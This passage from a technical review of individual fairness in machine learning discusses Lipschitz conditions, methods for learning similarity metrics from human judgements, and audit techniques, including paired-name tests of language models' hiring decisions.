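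Predicting salaries avoids this problem, because shrinking the predictions increases the error in dollars. A light residual penalty reduced both the root mean squared error, from $5,252 to $5,097, and the average difference between neighbours, from 0.083 to 0.074 on the logarithmic scale. A stronger penalty reduced that difference to 0.063 but raised the error to $5,586. The Laplacian penalty reduced the difference much further, to 0.033, but roughly doubled the error to $10,749.

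The effect on accuracy also varied in two small data sets on the time until an event, which Zhao and Ng tested with five random splits each. They measured how often a risk model correctly predicted which of two people would have the event first, where guessing gives 0.5. The strongest penalty raised this score from 0.56 to 0.64 among released prisoners but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.54 among heart-attack patients. Smoothing can stop a model from fitting noise when similar people have similar outcomes, but it can also remove real differences in risk.

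### Group gaps in the same runs

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* measures both individual and group fairness in the same runs, whereas Zhao and Ng do not report gaps between groups. Its method starts with the scores from a logistic regression and repeatedly moves each one towards the scores of linked people, which is similar to taking a few steps towards minimising the Laplacian penalty. One graph links each person to their nearest neighbours, and another links them to everyone within a fixed radius. A third adds an artificial node for each sensitive group and links these nodes to each other, which is meant to bring the group averages together.

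The parity gap below is the difference in the rate of positive predictions between two age groups in German Credit, two racial groups in COMPAS, and men and women in Adult. Inconsistency is the average difference between a person's prediction and the mean prediction for their five nearest neighbours. Both are in percentage points.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
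| German Credit | logistic regression | 79.3% | 26.3 | 34.9 |
| German Credit | nearest neighbours | 77.6% | 13.1 | 30.4 |
| German Credit | neighbours and group nodes | 77.7% | 27.2 | 32.2 |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 95.5% | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| COMPAS | nearest neighbours | 95.0% | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Adult | logistic regression | 80.5% | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Adult | nearest neighbours | 80.9% | 14.1 | 16.8 |
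| Adult | fixed radius | 73.8% | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Adult | group nodes | 73.4% | 1.7 | 3.5 |

On German Credit, the nearest-neighbour graph improved both measures and halved the parity gap. The paper attributes this to neighbourhoods that include people from both groups. Adding the group nodes, which were meant to improve parity, removed the improvement in parity. On COMPAS, the two measures moved in opposite directions, but by no more than the variation between training runs. The 95% accuracy is also suspicious, since models usually get about two thirds of these cases right. One of the 95 features may reveal the outcome.

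On Adult, the nearest-neighbour graph made both measures worse. The other two graphs improved both, but the resulting models were less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 75% of the time. The measured gap in error rates also rose from 5 percentage points to 49 with the fixed-radius graph and 35 with the group-node graph, though it varied widely between runs.

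These results may be due to how the study chose its settings. For each method, it kept the settings that maximised accuracy minus parity gap minus inconsistency. On Adult, logistic regression scores about 67 by this rule and the fixed-radius model about 68, but a constant predictor would score 75. On German Credit, a constant predictor would score 70, compared with 34 for the nearest-neighbour graph. The rule therefore favours models that give people similar predictions, even when those predictions are hardly useful.

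*On the use of graph models* concludes that nearest-neighbour graphs are generally the best choice for both kinds of fairness. It supports this with a table presented as an average over all three data sets, but the table's figures match only the German Credit results. In 100 simulations, the nearest-neighbour graph reduced inconsistency by about a third and barely changed the parity gap, while the group nodes widened the gap.

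A useful joint improvement would narrow the parity gap without reducing predictive information, but these runs do not isolate that effect. Reducing a predictor's Lipschitz constant lowers the earthmover upper bound on the parity gap, but the gap itself can still rise or fall within that bound. Smoothing between members of different groups tends to narrow the gap, while smoothing mostly within groups may leave it unchanged.

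Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed 16 works that address both kinds of fairness. The most common approach trains a model on a combined objective,

prediction loss + λ_G × group penalty + λ_I × individual penalty,

and varies the two multipliers to trace the available trade-offs. They cite a 2022 doctoral thesis by Wanying Zhou as evidence that improving group fairness can worsen individual fairness in practice. They also describe a method from Li, Wu and Su that requires the treatment of similar people to agree with their true outcomes, on the view that some apparent conflicts come from biased data.

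The review compares the methods' designs and computing requirements but not the sizes of their effects, so it cannot show how often the two kinds of fairness improve together. The evidence also comes from a narrow set of data, with Adult and German Credit each appearing in nine of the 16 works and COMPAS in eight. Only one work systematically examines how fairness, accuracy and computing requirements affect one another.

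### Testing with the training metric

Most of these experiments use the same metric to train a model and to test it. *On the use of graph models* uses Euclidean distance both to build its graphs and to measure inconsistency, and leaves tests with a different metric to future work. Zhao and Ng describe the average difference between neighbours as an independent check. It is independent of the residual formula, but it still depends on the training metric because they find the neighbours with the same transformed features and radius that they use in training.

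If such a test uses new people, it can still show that the training method works as intended, that the improvement carries over to people outside the training data, and how much accuracy is lost. But it cannot show whether the metric identifies the right people as similar. Suppose a lender's metric puts two equally creditworthy applicants at distance 0.6 because they live in different neighbourhoods. A model with L = 1 may give them scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and pass. Under a metric that ignores neighbourhood, they are at distance zero and the same scores are a violation. Testing more applicants with the lender's metric would not reveal this.

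Tests that swap a person's sex or age group, like those on German Credit, do not depend on the similarity metric, but they can miss redundant encodings, which are other features that reveal a protected attribute, such as home address.

Even measures based on similar neighbourhoods can differ on who is treated unusually. Zhao and Ng compared their residual with a measure from Waller and colleagues (2025), the share of a person's five nearest neighbours who receive the same yes-or-no decision. Averaged over everyone, both measures improved as the penalty grew stronger. But in the models without a penalty, the correlation between the two rankings of individuals was only about 0.26 on Adult and slightly below zero on COMPAS. One person in the Adult data received the same decision as all five neighbours, yet had a larger residual than 99.7% of the test group. An auditor could therefore select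 very different people for review depending on which measure they used.

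## Studies that try to obtain the metric

The guarantee is only as good as the metric, which Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* that they knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks. Researchers have therefore tried to learn metrics, mostly from people's judgements of who is similar to whom.

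### How errors in the metric weaken the guarantee

Let d be the true metric and d̂ an estimate of it. A predictor that satisfies the condition with L = 1 under the estimate has D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d̂(x, y) for every pair. If the estimate is within η of the true distance, then d̂(x, y) ≤ d(x, y) + η, so

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) + η,

and the guarantee loses η. If the estimate instead overstates distances by at most a factor C, the limit becomes C·d(x, y). For a predictor with constant L under the estimate, the loss is L·η in the first case and the constant can rise to L·C in the second.

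Suppose the estimated distances between the three loan applicants are all 0.05 too large, at 0.15 (A and B), 0.35 (B and C) and 0.45 (A and C). Approval probabilities of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.25 satisfy the Lipschitz condition under these estimates. Under the true distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, two pairs exceed the limit by 0.05, and the Lipschitz constant is 1.5 because of A and B. The same additive error matters most for the closest pairs. If two people are at distance zero, any overestimate permits the predictor to give them different outputs, and if it does, no finite L satisfies the condition under the true metric.

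Underestimating distances preserves the guarantee but makes the condition stricter, which reduces accuracy. If the estimate were zero for every pair, only constant predictors would be allowed. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, therefore looks for an α-submetric, an estimate that may fall below the true distance but never exceeds it by more than α. Subtracting α from every estimate, and replacing any negative result with zero, ensures that no estimate exceeds the true distance, so the guarantee holds in full.

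The subtraction can break the triangle inequality, which the theorem on extending a predictor to new people requires. For example, subtracting 0.05 from each of the true distances between A, B and C leaves 0.05 from A to B, 0.25 from B to C and 0.35 from A to C, so the direct distance from A to C is longer than the 0.30 route through B. Replacing each distance with the length of the shortest route restores the inequality, and it cannot create an overestimate because it never lengthens a distance.

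### Asking an arbiter

Ilvento's method relies on a human arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the task well and can recognise similarity but can't write a formula for it. The arbiter answers two main kinds of question. A real-valued query asks how far apart two people are, and a triplet query asks whether person a is closer to b or to c. Ilvento expects people to find triplets much easier, because few are used to giving consistent numerical distances. But a Lipschitz condition also requires some numerical answers to set the scale, since doubling every distance would leave all the triplet answers unchanged.

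The method picks one person r as a representative and estimates every other distance by

d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, the difference between x's and y's distances from a reference person r is never more than d(x, y). Triplet queries, which ask which of two people is closer to r, sort everyone by distance from r. A few numerical queries then show where in that order the distance increases. For N people and an error tolerance of α, this takes on the order of N log N triplet queries and max(1/α, log N) numerical ones. With 1,000 people and α = 0.05, that is about 10,000 triplet queries and 20 numerical ones, ignoring constants, while a full metric covers 499,500 pairs.

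With a single representative, the estimated distance between a pair can be far too low. If B is the representative, A is 0.1 away and C is 0.3 away, so the estimated distance between A and C is 0.2, half the true value. If A is the representative, all three estimates are exact. Taking the largest estimate from several representatives gives the most accurate of them for each pair and never overestimates the true distance.

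Ilvento proves that randomly chosen representatives are enough if many people have plenty of close neighbours. In one of the paper's examples, 31% of people are within 0.1 of at least 4% of the population. For a 95% chance of success, the formula requires about 155 representatives. With 1,000 people, that means about 1.5 million triplet answers, three times the number of pairs. The theorem keeps distances from shrinking too much for at most 52% of pairs. Ilvento calls these guarantees conservative and suggests choosing representatives more carefully in practice.

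Ilvento assumes that a learner can predict from someone's features whether they are within a given distance of a representative, which extends the metric to people the arbiter has never seen. The learned metric may overestimate the distance by α or more for a small share of pairs. A predictor trained on it is approximately metric-fair in Rothblum and Yona's sense, so the violations could be concentrated on a few people.

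The main results also assume that the arbiter never changes opinion or gives contradictory answers, and that multiple arbiters all agree. In a relaxed version, the arbiter can declare a comparison too close to call and give slightly wrong numbers, but must still get larger differences right. When arbiters disagree slightly, Ilvento suggests using the smallest of their distances, which satisfies the strictest of them. When they disagree strongly, Ilvento recommends that they discuss the case, since the cause could be a gap in expertise, an error in the data or a real lack of social consensus.

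### Learning from comparable examples

Mukherjee and colleagues learn a Mahalanobis metric from examples that people already consider comparable. Their first method, FACE, starts with groups of people who should be treated the same. It assumes that each person's features are the sum of a sensitive part, a relevant part and noise. Within a group, the relevant part hardly varies, so the directions with the most variation should be the sensitive ones. FACE finds a chosen number of these directions and gives them zero weight in the metric.

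This works only if the sensitive part varies more than everything else. Let R be the ratio of the weakest sensitive variation to the strongest variation from other sources. The error in the estimated matrix is at most

1/(R − 1) + a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n,

where n is the number of examples. If R is 11, the first term is 0.1. If R is 2, it is 1, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1. Collecting more examples does not reduce this term. Only more closely matched groups do.

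The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs of people that someone has labelled comparable or not. It assumes that two people at squared distance s are labelled comparable with probability 2/(1 + eˢ), which is 100% when s = 0, about 54% when s = 1 and about 10% when s = 3. It then finds the matrix that makes the observed labels most likely. EXPLORE tolerates inconsistent labels better than FACE but extracts less information from large groups.

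Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They treated 1,200 popular baby names as comparable because they thought a task such as screening résumés should treat all names alike. Under ordinary distances, all seven tests for biased associations were statistically significant, including one that linked African-American names with unpleasant words. Each method made five of the seven non-significant, while harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, remained. Neither method removed the association of mathematics with men and the arts with women, perhaps because names carry little information about it. A non-significant association can still be sizeable, as in the test on youth and age, where EXPLORE reduced the standardised effect only from 1.0 to 0.6.

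A second experiment, on the Adult income data, used recorded income classes and sex instead of human judgments to label pairs. Two people counted as comparable if they were of opposite sex and in the same income class, and as incomparable if their income classes differed. Training SenSR with the resulting metric gave a balanced accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 78.9% for SenSR's own metric and 82.9% for ordinary training. The share of predictions that stayed the same when marital status changed was 96.6%, compared with 93.4% and 84.8%, respectively. But a metric learned from recorded incomes treats people as similar when they earned similar amounts, so it reflects any discrimination in pay.

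### Learning from triplets with mistaken answers

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only triplet queries and allow experts to make mistakes. They assume a Mahalanobis metric and a Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. When an expert decides whether i is more like j or k, the probability of choosing k is

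1 / (1 + e^−(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²)).

If the squared distances to j and k are 3 and 1, the expert correctly chooses k 88% of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert is equally likely to choose either one.

This assumption lets the method recover a scale without asking experts for numbers, but the scale depends on how reliably they answer. B is 0.1 from A and 0.3 from C, so an expert who follows the model would choose A as the more similar only 52% of the time. If every distance were ten times as large, the expert would almost always choose A. The method therefore infers smaller distances when an expert answers carelessly. The answers also don't determine how much difference in treatment a given distance should permit, so someone still has to choose L.

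The algorithm has two stages. The first treats the answers about each person i as the results of a tournament among everyone else, in which the person further from i wins. An existing ranking method turns these results into a random walk that spends more time on the winners. The logarithm of the share of time spent on each person gives that person's squared distance from i, up to an unknown constant that depends on i. Subtracting row and column averages from the table of squared distances removes these constants, and an eigenvector calculation (the "spectral" step) then gives a first estimate of the matrix S.

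In the second stage, the algorithm writes S as AAᵀ and uses gradient descent on A to reduce the average of log(1 + e^−m) over all answers, where m is the squared distance to the rejected person minus the squared distance to the chosen one. This loss is not convex in A, so gradient descent from an arbitrary start might not converge quickly to the right answer. Olson and colleagues prove that the loss is well behaved near the true solution, apart from rotations of A that leave S unchanged, and that the first stage provides a starting point close enough for this result to apply.

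After T steps of gradient descent with n people, the error in the matrix is at most a constant times

e^−T + 1/n.

The first term soon becomes negligible, while the second depends on the data. The theorem assumes that the number of features is fixed, that their values are not extreme, and that a constant share of all possible triplets is answered. Since the number of triplets grows roughly with the cube of the number of people, halving the second term requires twice as many people and about eight times as many answers.

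A small error in the matrix can cause a large error in a small distance. The squared distance between x and y is wrong by at most the matrix error times ‖x − y‖². If this bound is 0.01, a true distance of 1 becomes at most about 1.005, but a true distance of 0 can become 0.1. The learned metric is therefore least reliable for the most similar people, whom the Lipschitz condition requires a predictor to treat most alike.

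Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine synthetic and five real data sets. No real metric was available, so they generated a random one for each data set and simulated the experts' answers with the Bradley–Terry model. The estimates converged quickly to the true metric. The synthetic sets had 120 people with 20 features each, and the algorithm received answers to half of all triplets, or about 840,000. At ten seconds per answer, a human expert would need about 2,300 hours.

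They then trained neural networks with SenSeI under the learned metric and measured fairness under both metrics. One measure was the Lipschitz constant for the people in the data. To compute the other, ζ, they moved each person to a similar point where the model does worse, then averaged the ratio of the loss after the move to the loss before. A fair model should therefore score close to 1. The table shows five of the 14 data sets.

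| Data | L, learned metric | L, true metric | ζ, learned metric | ζ, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 2.47 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 1.003 |
| Employment | 7.38 | 6.45 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Diabetes | 2.42 | 2.52 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Community crime | 6.20 | 5.89 | 1.110 | 1.183 |
| Synthetic, correlated features | 13.6 | 26.1 | 0.999 | 1.002 |

The two values of ζ differed by less than 1% on every data set except the crime data, where they differed by 6%. Olson and colleagues conclude that fairness under the learned metric is enough for similar fairness under the true one. That conclusion holds for ζ, which is an average, but the Lipschitz constants differed by up to 160%, and in six of the 14 data sets the constant was smaller under the learned metric than under the true one. In the last row of the table, the true constant is nearly twice the measured one. Olson and colleagues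 attribute this to dividing by very small distances and prefer ζ for that reason, but the original Lipschitz condition is meant to limit differences in treatment between people who are that close. Measuring ζ under an unrelated metric would also have helped, since a network whose outputs hardly vary would score close to 1 under almost any metric.

### Reporting violations instead of distances

A regulator may be able to recognise unfair treatment even if it cannot measure similarity. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) study a lender that assigns each of k applicants a probability of selection in each round. An auditor then identifies every pair whose probabilities differed by more than the metric allows, but does not say by how much. From each report, the lender learns that the distance between those two people is smaller than the gap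 in their probabilities.

If the metric is a Mahalanobis distance on m features and the auditor is always right, their algorithm exceeds the permitted difference by more than ε in at most about

k²m² log(m/ε)

rounds, ignoring constants. With two applicants per round, ten features and ε = 0.01, that is about 2,800 rounds, however long the lender stays in business. The reward it loses compared with the best fair policy grows like m√T over T rounds, plus a smaller term. The applicants in the 2,800 rounds still receive unfair treatment, and the condition never compares people from different rounds, so two identical applicants a month apart can have different chances.

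*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) requires the auditor to name only one violation per round. It also drops the assumption of a Mahalanobis distance and allows similarity functions that are not metrics.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, collect the judgements before training. For each pair, a person can require equal treatment, require that one be treated at least as well as the other, or leave the pair unconstrained. The Lipschitz condition cannot express the second of these requirements. The algorithm then finds the most accurate predictor that satisfies the answers to within a chosen tolerance. The answers need not be consistent with any metric, or with each other. They constrain only the pairs people mark. For other pairs, the only limit on differences in treatment is a statistical guarantee that covers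 new pairs drawn in the same way.

### Judgements from human participants

Jung and colleagues tried their framework with 43 undergraduates at one university. Each saw 50 randomly chosen pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, without being told who had reoffended, and decided whether the two should receive equal predictions. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 per student.

The students differed greatly in how much accuracy a model would lose by satisfying their views of fairness. For some, a small increase in error removed most of the unfairness they had identified, while for others the best available option was to mix the most accurate model with random guessing. Error generally rose with the number of constraints a student imposed, with a correlation of 0.69. But even among students with about 16 constraints, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points, within a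 full range of 32% to 50%. When Jung and colleagues pooled all the constraints, about a quarter of them accounted for the entire loss of accuracy.

The study measured how demanding each student was, not how often two students agreed about the same pair. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) allows a closer comparison because all its participants judged the same 200 defendants. The researchers recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Participants rated each defendant's risk of reoffending on a five-point scale and decided whether to grant bail.

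| Participant's rating of the risk | Granted bail, average | Strictest participant | Most lenient participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

People who gave a defendant the same risk rating could reach opposite decisions about bail, so a metric learned from bail decisions could differ from one learned from risk ratings. Opposite decisions do not prove that people disagreed about similarity, since a strict judge and a lenient one can share a metric.

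Wang and colleagues used the ratings to learn Mahalanobis metrics, assuming that a person who gives two defendants similar ratings considers them similar. The learned metrics reproduced comparisons between unseen defendants better than Euclidean distance did. When the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from the COMPAS tool, Euclidean distance got between 31% and 40% of comparisons wrong, depending on how clear-cut they were, and the better of the learned metrics got between 29% and 38% wrong. The improvement was only 2 to 5 percentage points, about as much as the results varied between runs, though Wang and colleagues call it large. The participants' ratings were also not a very accurate guide to risk, since their bail decisions matched what defendants went on to do only 62.4% of the time.

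Neither study shows how consistent each person was, because participants judged each case only once. Shah's 2026 survey was about tolerances instead, so it does not test whether a metric is right. All three studies used the same records from one Florida county. Jung and colleagues also warn that their student participants were not people affected by the tool, so the results should not guide changes to it.

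### Credit scores as a ready-made metric

No field covered by these studies has an accepted task metric, and Olson and colleagues still described the lack of one as a barrier in 2026. Lending comes closest, because lenders already compare applicants by a single number, the credit score. A metric based on the difference between two applicants' scores would be specific to the task and easy to compute, and its form would be public.

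Using a credit score as the metric still requires a choice of scale. Suppose the odds of repayment double every 40 points, and an applicant with 600 points has a 20% risk of default. At 640 points the risk is about 11%, 9 percentage points lower. Between 760 and 800 points, the risk falls by less than 1 percentage point. A metric in points treats the two pairs as equally far apart, while a metric in risk puts the second pair more than ten times closer together. Applicants without a credit history have no score, so neither metric defines their distance from anyone.

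A credit score is itself a prediction. If each person's score implies a risk within e of their true risk, the distance between two people can be wrong by up to 2e, and the guarantee weakens by up to the same amount. With errors of up to 5 percentage points, two people with the same true risk could have approval probabilities 0.1 apart and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If the errors consistently overstate one group's risk, the metric permits a gap between groups, as a metric based on a biased test does.

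Gillen and colleagues discuss a more basic limitation of earlier work, which used creditworthiness itself as an implicit metric, with distance zero between any two applicants who would repay. This supplies a metric but ties fairness to the quantity the lender wants to predict. It cannot represent a goal such as compensating for past discrimination, which might require treating people with different predicted outcomes alike.

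*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) pursues that goal by comparing ranks within groups. It ranks defendants within each racial group by COMPAS score and treats those with similar ranks as similar, because its authors consider it virtually impossible for a person to compare defendants from different racial groups fairly. On the earlier credit scale, group S has applicants at 0.2 and 0.6, and group T has applicants at 0.4 and 0.8. Ranking within groups puts the lower halves of S and T at distance zero from each other, and does the same for the upper halves. Any predictor that satisfies the condition must then give both groups the same average approval rate. If the distance is instead the difference in scores, the same condition permits a gap of 0.2. Both metrics use the same scores, and choosing between them already requires a view of what is fair.

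## Audits that search for violations

An outside auditor usually cannot see the weights of a lender's model, which rules out a certificate. But if the lender lets the auditor submit applications and read the scores, two queries can be enough to prove that the model fails the Lipschitz condition. For example, if the agreed metric puts two applicants at distance 0.1 and the model scores them at 0.3 and 0.6, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 3, however the model treats everyone else.

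Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any violation of individual fairness should be demonstrable with finite evidence. A Lipschitz condition with a stated limit on the constant L meets this requirement, but the weaker claim that some finite L exists generally does not.

### What passing pairs establish

Pairs that pass can only raise the lower bound on L, however many the auditor tests.

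Random testing can still estimate the share of pairs that violate the condition. Approximate metric-fairness limits this share, and *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) uses it to measure individual unfairness. An auditor who tests 3,000 independent pairs and finds no violation can be 95% confident that the share is at most 0.1%.

But random pairs tend to be far apart, where violations are harder to find. Suppose a lender approves everyone above 0.5 on the credit scale and refuses everyone below, so no finite L satisfies the condition. If applicants are spread evenly, the largest ratio among 1,000 random pairs is typically about 40, and among a million pairs about 1,200. An auditor who chooses the queries needs far fewer. The auditor starts with applicants at 0 and 1, tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the decision changes, and repeats. After ten steps, the auditor has found two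 applicants less than 0.001 apart with opposite decisions, which proves that L must be at least 1,024.

This works because the credit scale has only one direction to search. With 40 features, the auditor also has to work out which combination of changes matters.

### A gradient search with a confidence level

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, use the model's gradient to choose the direction. The search starts from a real person with features x₀ and outcome y₀, and moves in small steps that increase

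ℓ(f(x), y₀) − λ·d(x, x₀)²,

where ℓ is the model's loss and λ sets the price of moving away from x₀ under the task metric. It ends at an imaginary similar person for whom the model does worse. The auditor then divides the loss there by the loss at the start, the same ratio that Olson and colleagues averaged to get ζ.

If the ratio has mean S and standard deviation V among n people, the auditor computes

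T = S − 1.645·V/√n

and declares the model unfair if T exceeds 1.25. The figure of 1.25 comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The analogy is loose, because the rule compares selection rates between groups and the test compares losses between similar individuals.

With S = 1.5 and V = 2, a sample of 400 people gives T ≈ 1.34, so the auditor rejects the model. A sample of 100 gives T ≈ 1.17, which is not enough evidence to reject it. In large samples, the chance of rejecting a model whose true average ratio is at most 1.25 is no more than 5%, however long the search runs. The chance of missing an unfair model has no such limit, because the search may stop too early or follow a poor route.

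Maity and colleagues applied the test to four ways of training a model on the Adult income data, with ten runs each. The odds gap below is the average, in percentage points, of the differences between men and women in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Odds gap | Average T | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 15.1 | 3.68 | 10 |
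| Sensitive directions removed from data | 82.5% | 14.7 | 1.66 | 9 |
| Reductions, a group fairness method | 80.0% | 0.1 | 5.71 | 10 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 7.4 | 1.02 | 0 |

The reductions method almost eliminated the gap between men and women but did worse on the individual test than ordinary training. On COMPAS it did slightly better than ordinary training, but the test still rejected it every time. SenSR's result is partly expected, since it trains against a search very similar to the test's and under a metric built in the same way.

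A model can pass this test and still violate the Lipschitz condition badly. In one simulation, the metric ignored the first of two features, so any model with a nonzero coefficient on that feature treated some people at distance zero differently, which violates the condition for every finite L. Models with a coefficient of up to about 1.5 still passed. A model whose ratio is 5 for one person in 20 and 1 for everyone else will usually pass too, because the mean is only 1.2.

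An error in the metric can cause false alarms too. When Maity and colleagues rotated the ignored direction by 5 or 10 degrees, the test began to reject models that relied heavily on the legitimate feature.

The method needs the model's gradients, so Maity and colleagues consider it most suitable for internal investigators. An outsider who sees numerical scores could estimate each gradient by changing one feature at a time. The search on the Adult data ran for 500 steps, so with 40 features this would take about 20,000 queries per person. An outsider who sees only yes-or-no decisions would learn almost nothing about the gradient, because most small changes to the features don't change the decision.

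*Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (2024) makes the same change to the records of two similar people, looking for a change that makes the model predict wrongly or treat them differently.

### Comparing people with their neighbours

Many audits avoid searching and compare each person with the most similar people in the data. The usual measure is the consistency score, which *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) traces to work by Zemel and colleagues in 2013:

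1 − average over all people i of |ŷᵢ − average ŷ of i's k nearest neighbours|,

where ŷ is the model's decision, 0 or 1. The open-source toolkit AIF360 uses five neighbours by default. The score requires only a data set and the model's decisions, so an outsider can compute it easily.

The consistency score, which compares each person's decision with those of their nearest neighbours, is a weak test of the Lipschitz condition. Suppose 1,000 applicants are evenly spaced along the credit scale and the lender uses a cut-off at 0.5. With four neighbours each, only the four applicants closest to the cut-off have a neighbour with a different decision, so the score is 0.9985 out of 1 despite the jump at the cut-off. An unusual applicant's nearest neighbours may also be far away, in which case a difference in treatment could be legitimate.

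Waller and colleagues (2025) were concerned that the average hides what happens to individuals and that the score is sensitive to the metric, as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* notes. They also report the share of people whose own score reaches a threshold. An average of 0.9 could mean that half the population is treated differently from one neighbour in five, or that a tenth is treated differently from all five. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone passes in the first case and 10% fail in the second.

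In Zhao and Ng's tests, a stronger fairness penalty raised the average from 0.893 to 0.947 on Adult and from 0.880 to 0.990 on COMPAS. However, part of such a rise can come from giving more people the same decision.

The choice of neighbours can be unstable. In *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026), Binita Maity (not Subha Maity, who led the 2021 work) holds the model's predictions fixed and examines how the audit changes when everyone's recorded features shift slightly. If each record moves by at most ε, the distance between two people changes by at most 2ε, so a person's neighbours can move up to 2ε further away while everyone else moves up to 2ε closer. The set of neighbours is certain to stay the same only if the margin, the gap between the furthest neighbour and the nearest non-neighbour, exceeds 4ε.

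No smaller threshold works in general. If a person's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours are equally far away, the margin is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Such ties are likely to be common in data with few features or many categories. Each replaced neighbour can change a person's consistency score by up to 1/k, or 0.1 with ten neighbours.

The experiments used logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and a set of bank customers, with ten neighbours and 30 random perturbations at each setting. COMPAS had the smallest margins and lost the most neighbours. The scores changed least when Maity summarised each neighbourhood by its median or a trimmed mean, and most when Maity used the worst neighbour. The median and trimmed mean make an audit more repeatable by discounting the extreme differences that the Lipschitz condition forbids. This is a problem for auditors because the condition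 depends on the worst pair.

### Applications that differ only in a name

In a paired-application audit, the auditor creates neighbours instead of having to find them. She writes two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers, and researchers now use it on language models.

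Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They modelled their design on a field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. Employers in that experiment called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Each language model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The model decided, yes or no, whether to offer a phone screen, and was set to always choose its most probable answer.

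The gap below is the callback rate for White names minus the rate for Black names, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 1,396 (5.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | 3,643 (15.2%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 547 (2.3%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | at least 547 (2.3%) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues stress this reversal, but the last column matters more for individual fairness. If names should not count, the two candidates are at distance zero, and any difference between their decisions is a violation, whichever candidate benefits.

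The gap in average callback rates reflects only the violations that do not cancel out. For GPT-5.4-mini, it amounts to about 34 pairs and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But GPT-5.4-mini gave different decisions to the two members of at least 547 pairs, since Gemma's count of 547 was the lowest among the models released since 2024. An audit of average callback rates would therefore miss hundreds of violations of the Lipschitz condition.

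Race may not have caused every difference in these counts. Any change of name may alter a model's answer, and hosted models sometimes answer the same prompt differently even at this setting. Testing pairs with two White names, or submitting the same application twice, would show how many differences occur without a change of race. The yes-or-no format also hides the size of each violation, since a tiny change in the model's probability of answering yes can flip its answer.

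Other audits suggest that results depend heavily on how the audit is designed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran that varied only names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the demographic signals did. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, so even the direction of the measured bias could depend on the signal. A model that passes a test based on names may therefore still react to dialect or address.

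### Testing at positive distances

Paired applications, like proofs that a sensitive attribute makes no difference, test the Lipschitz condition only at distance zero. A model that does not use names passes this test even if one extra month of experience raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 90%.

Even the claim that two people are at distance zero depends on a judgement about the metric. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked people which characteristics should count when comparing defendants' risk of reoffending. They concluded that similarity should take account of age and sex but ignore race. Under such a metric, two defendants who differ only in sex are a positive distance apart, so different scores need not be a violation.

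To test pairs at positive distances, an auditor needs to know each distance and the limit on L. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) suggests that credit scores, insurance risk scores or a regulator could supply the distances. The auditor could then vary qualifications as well as names, for example by adding a month of experience at a time, and check whether the output changes by more than the limit on L times the distance.

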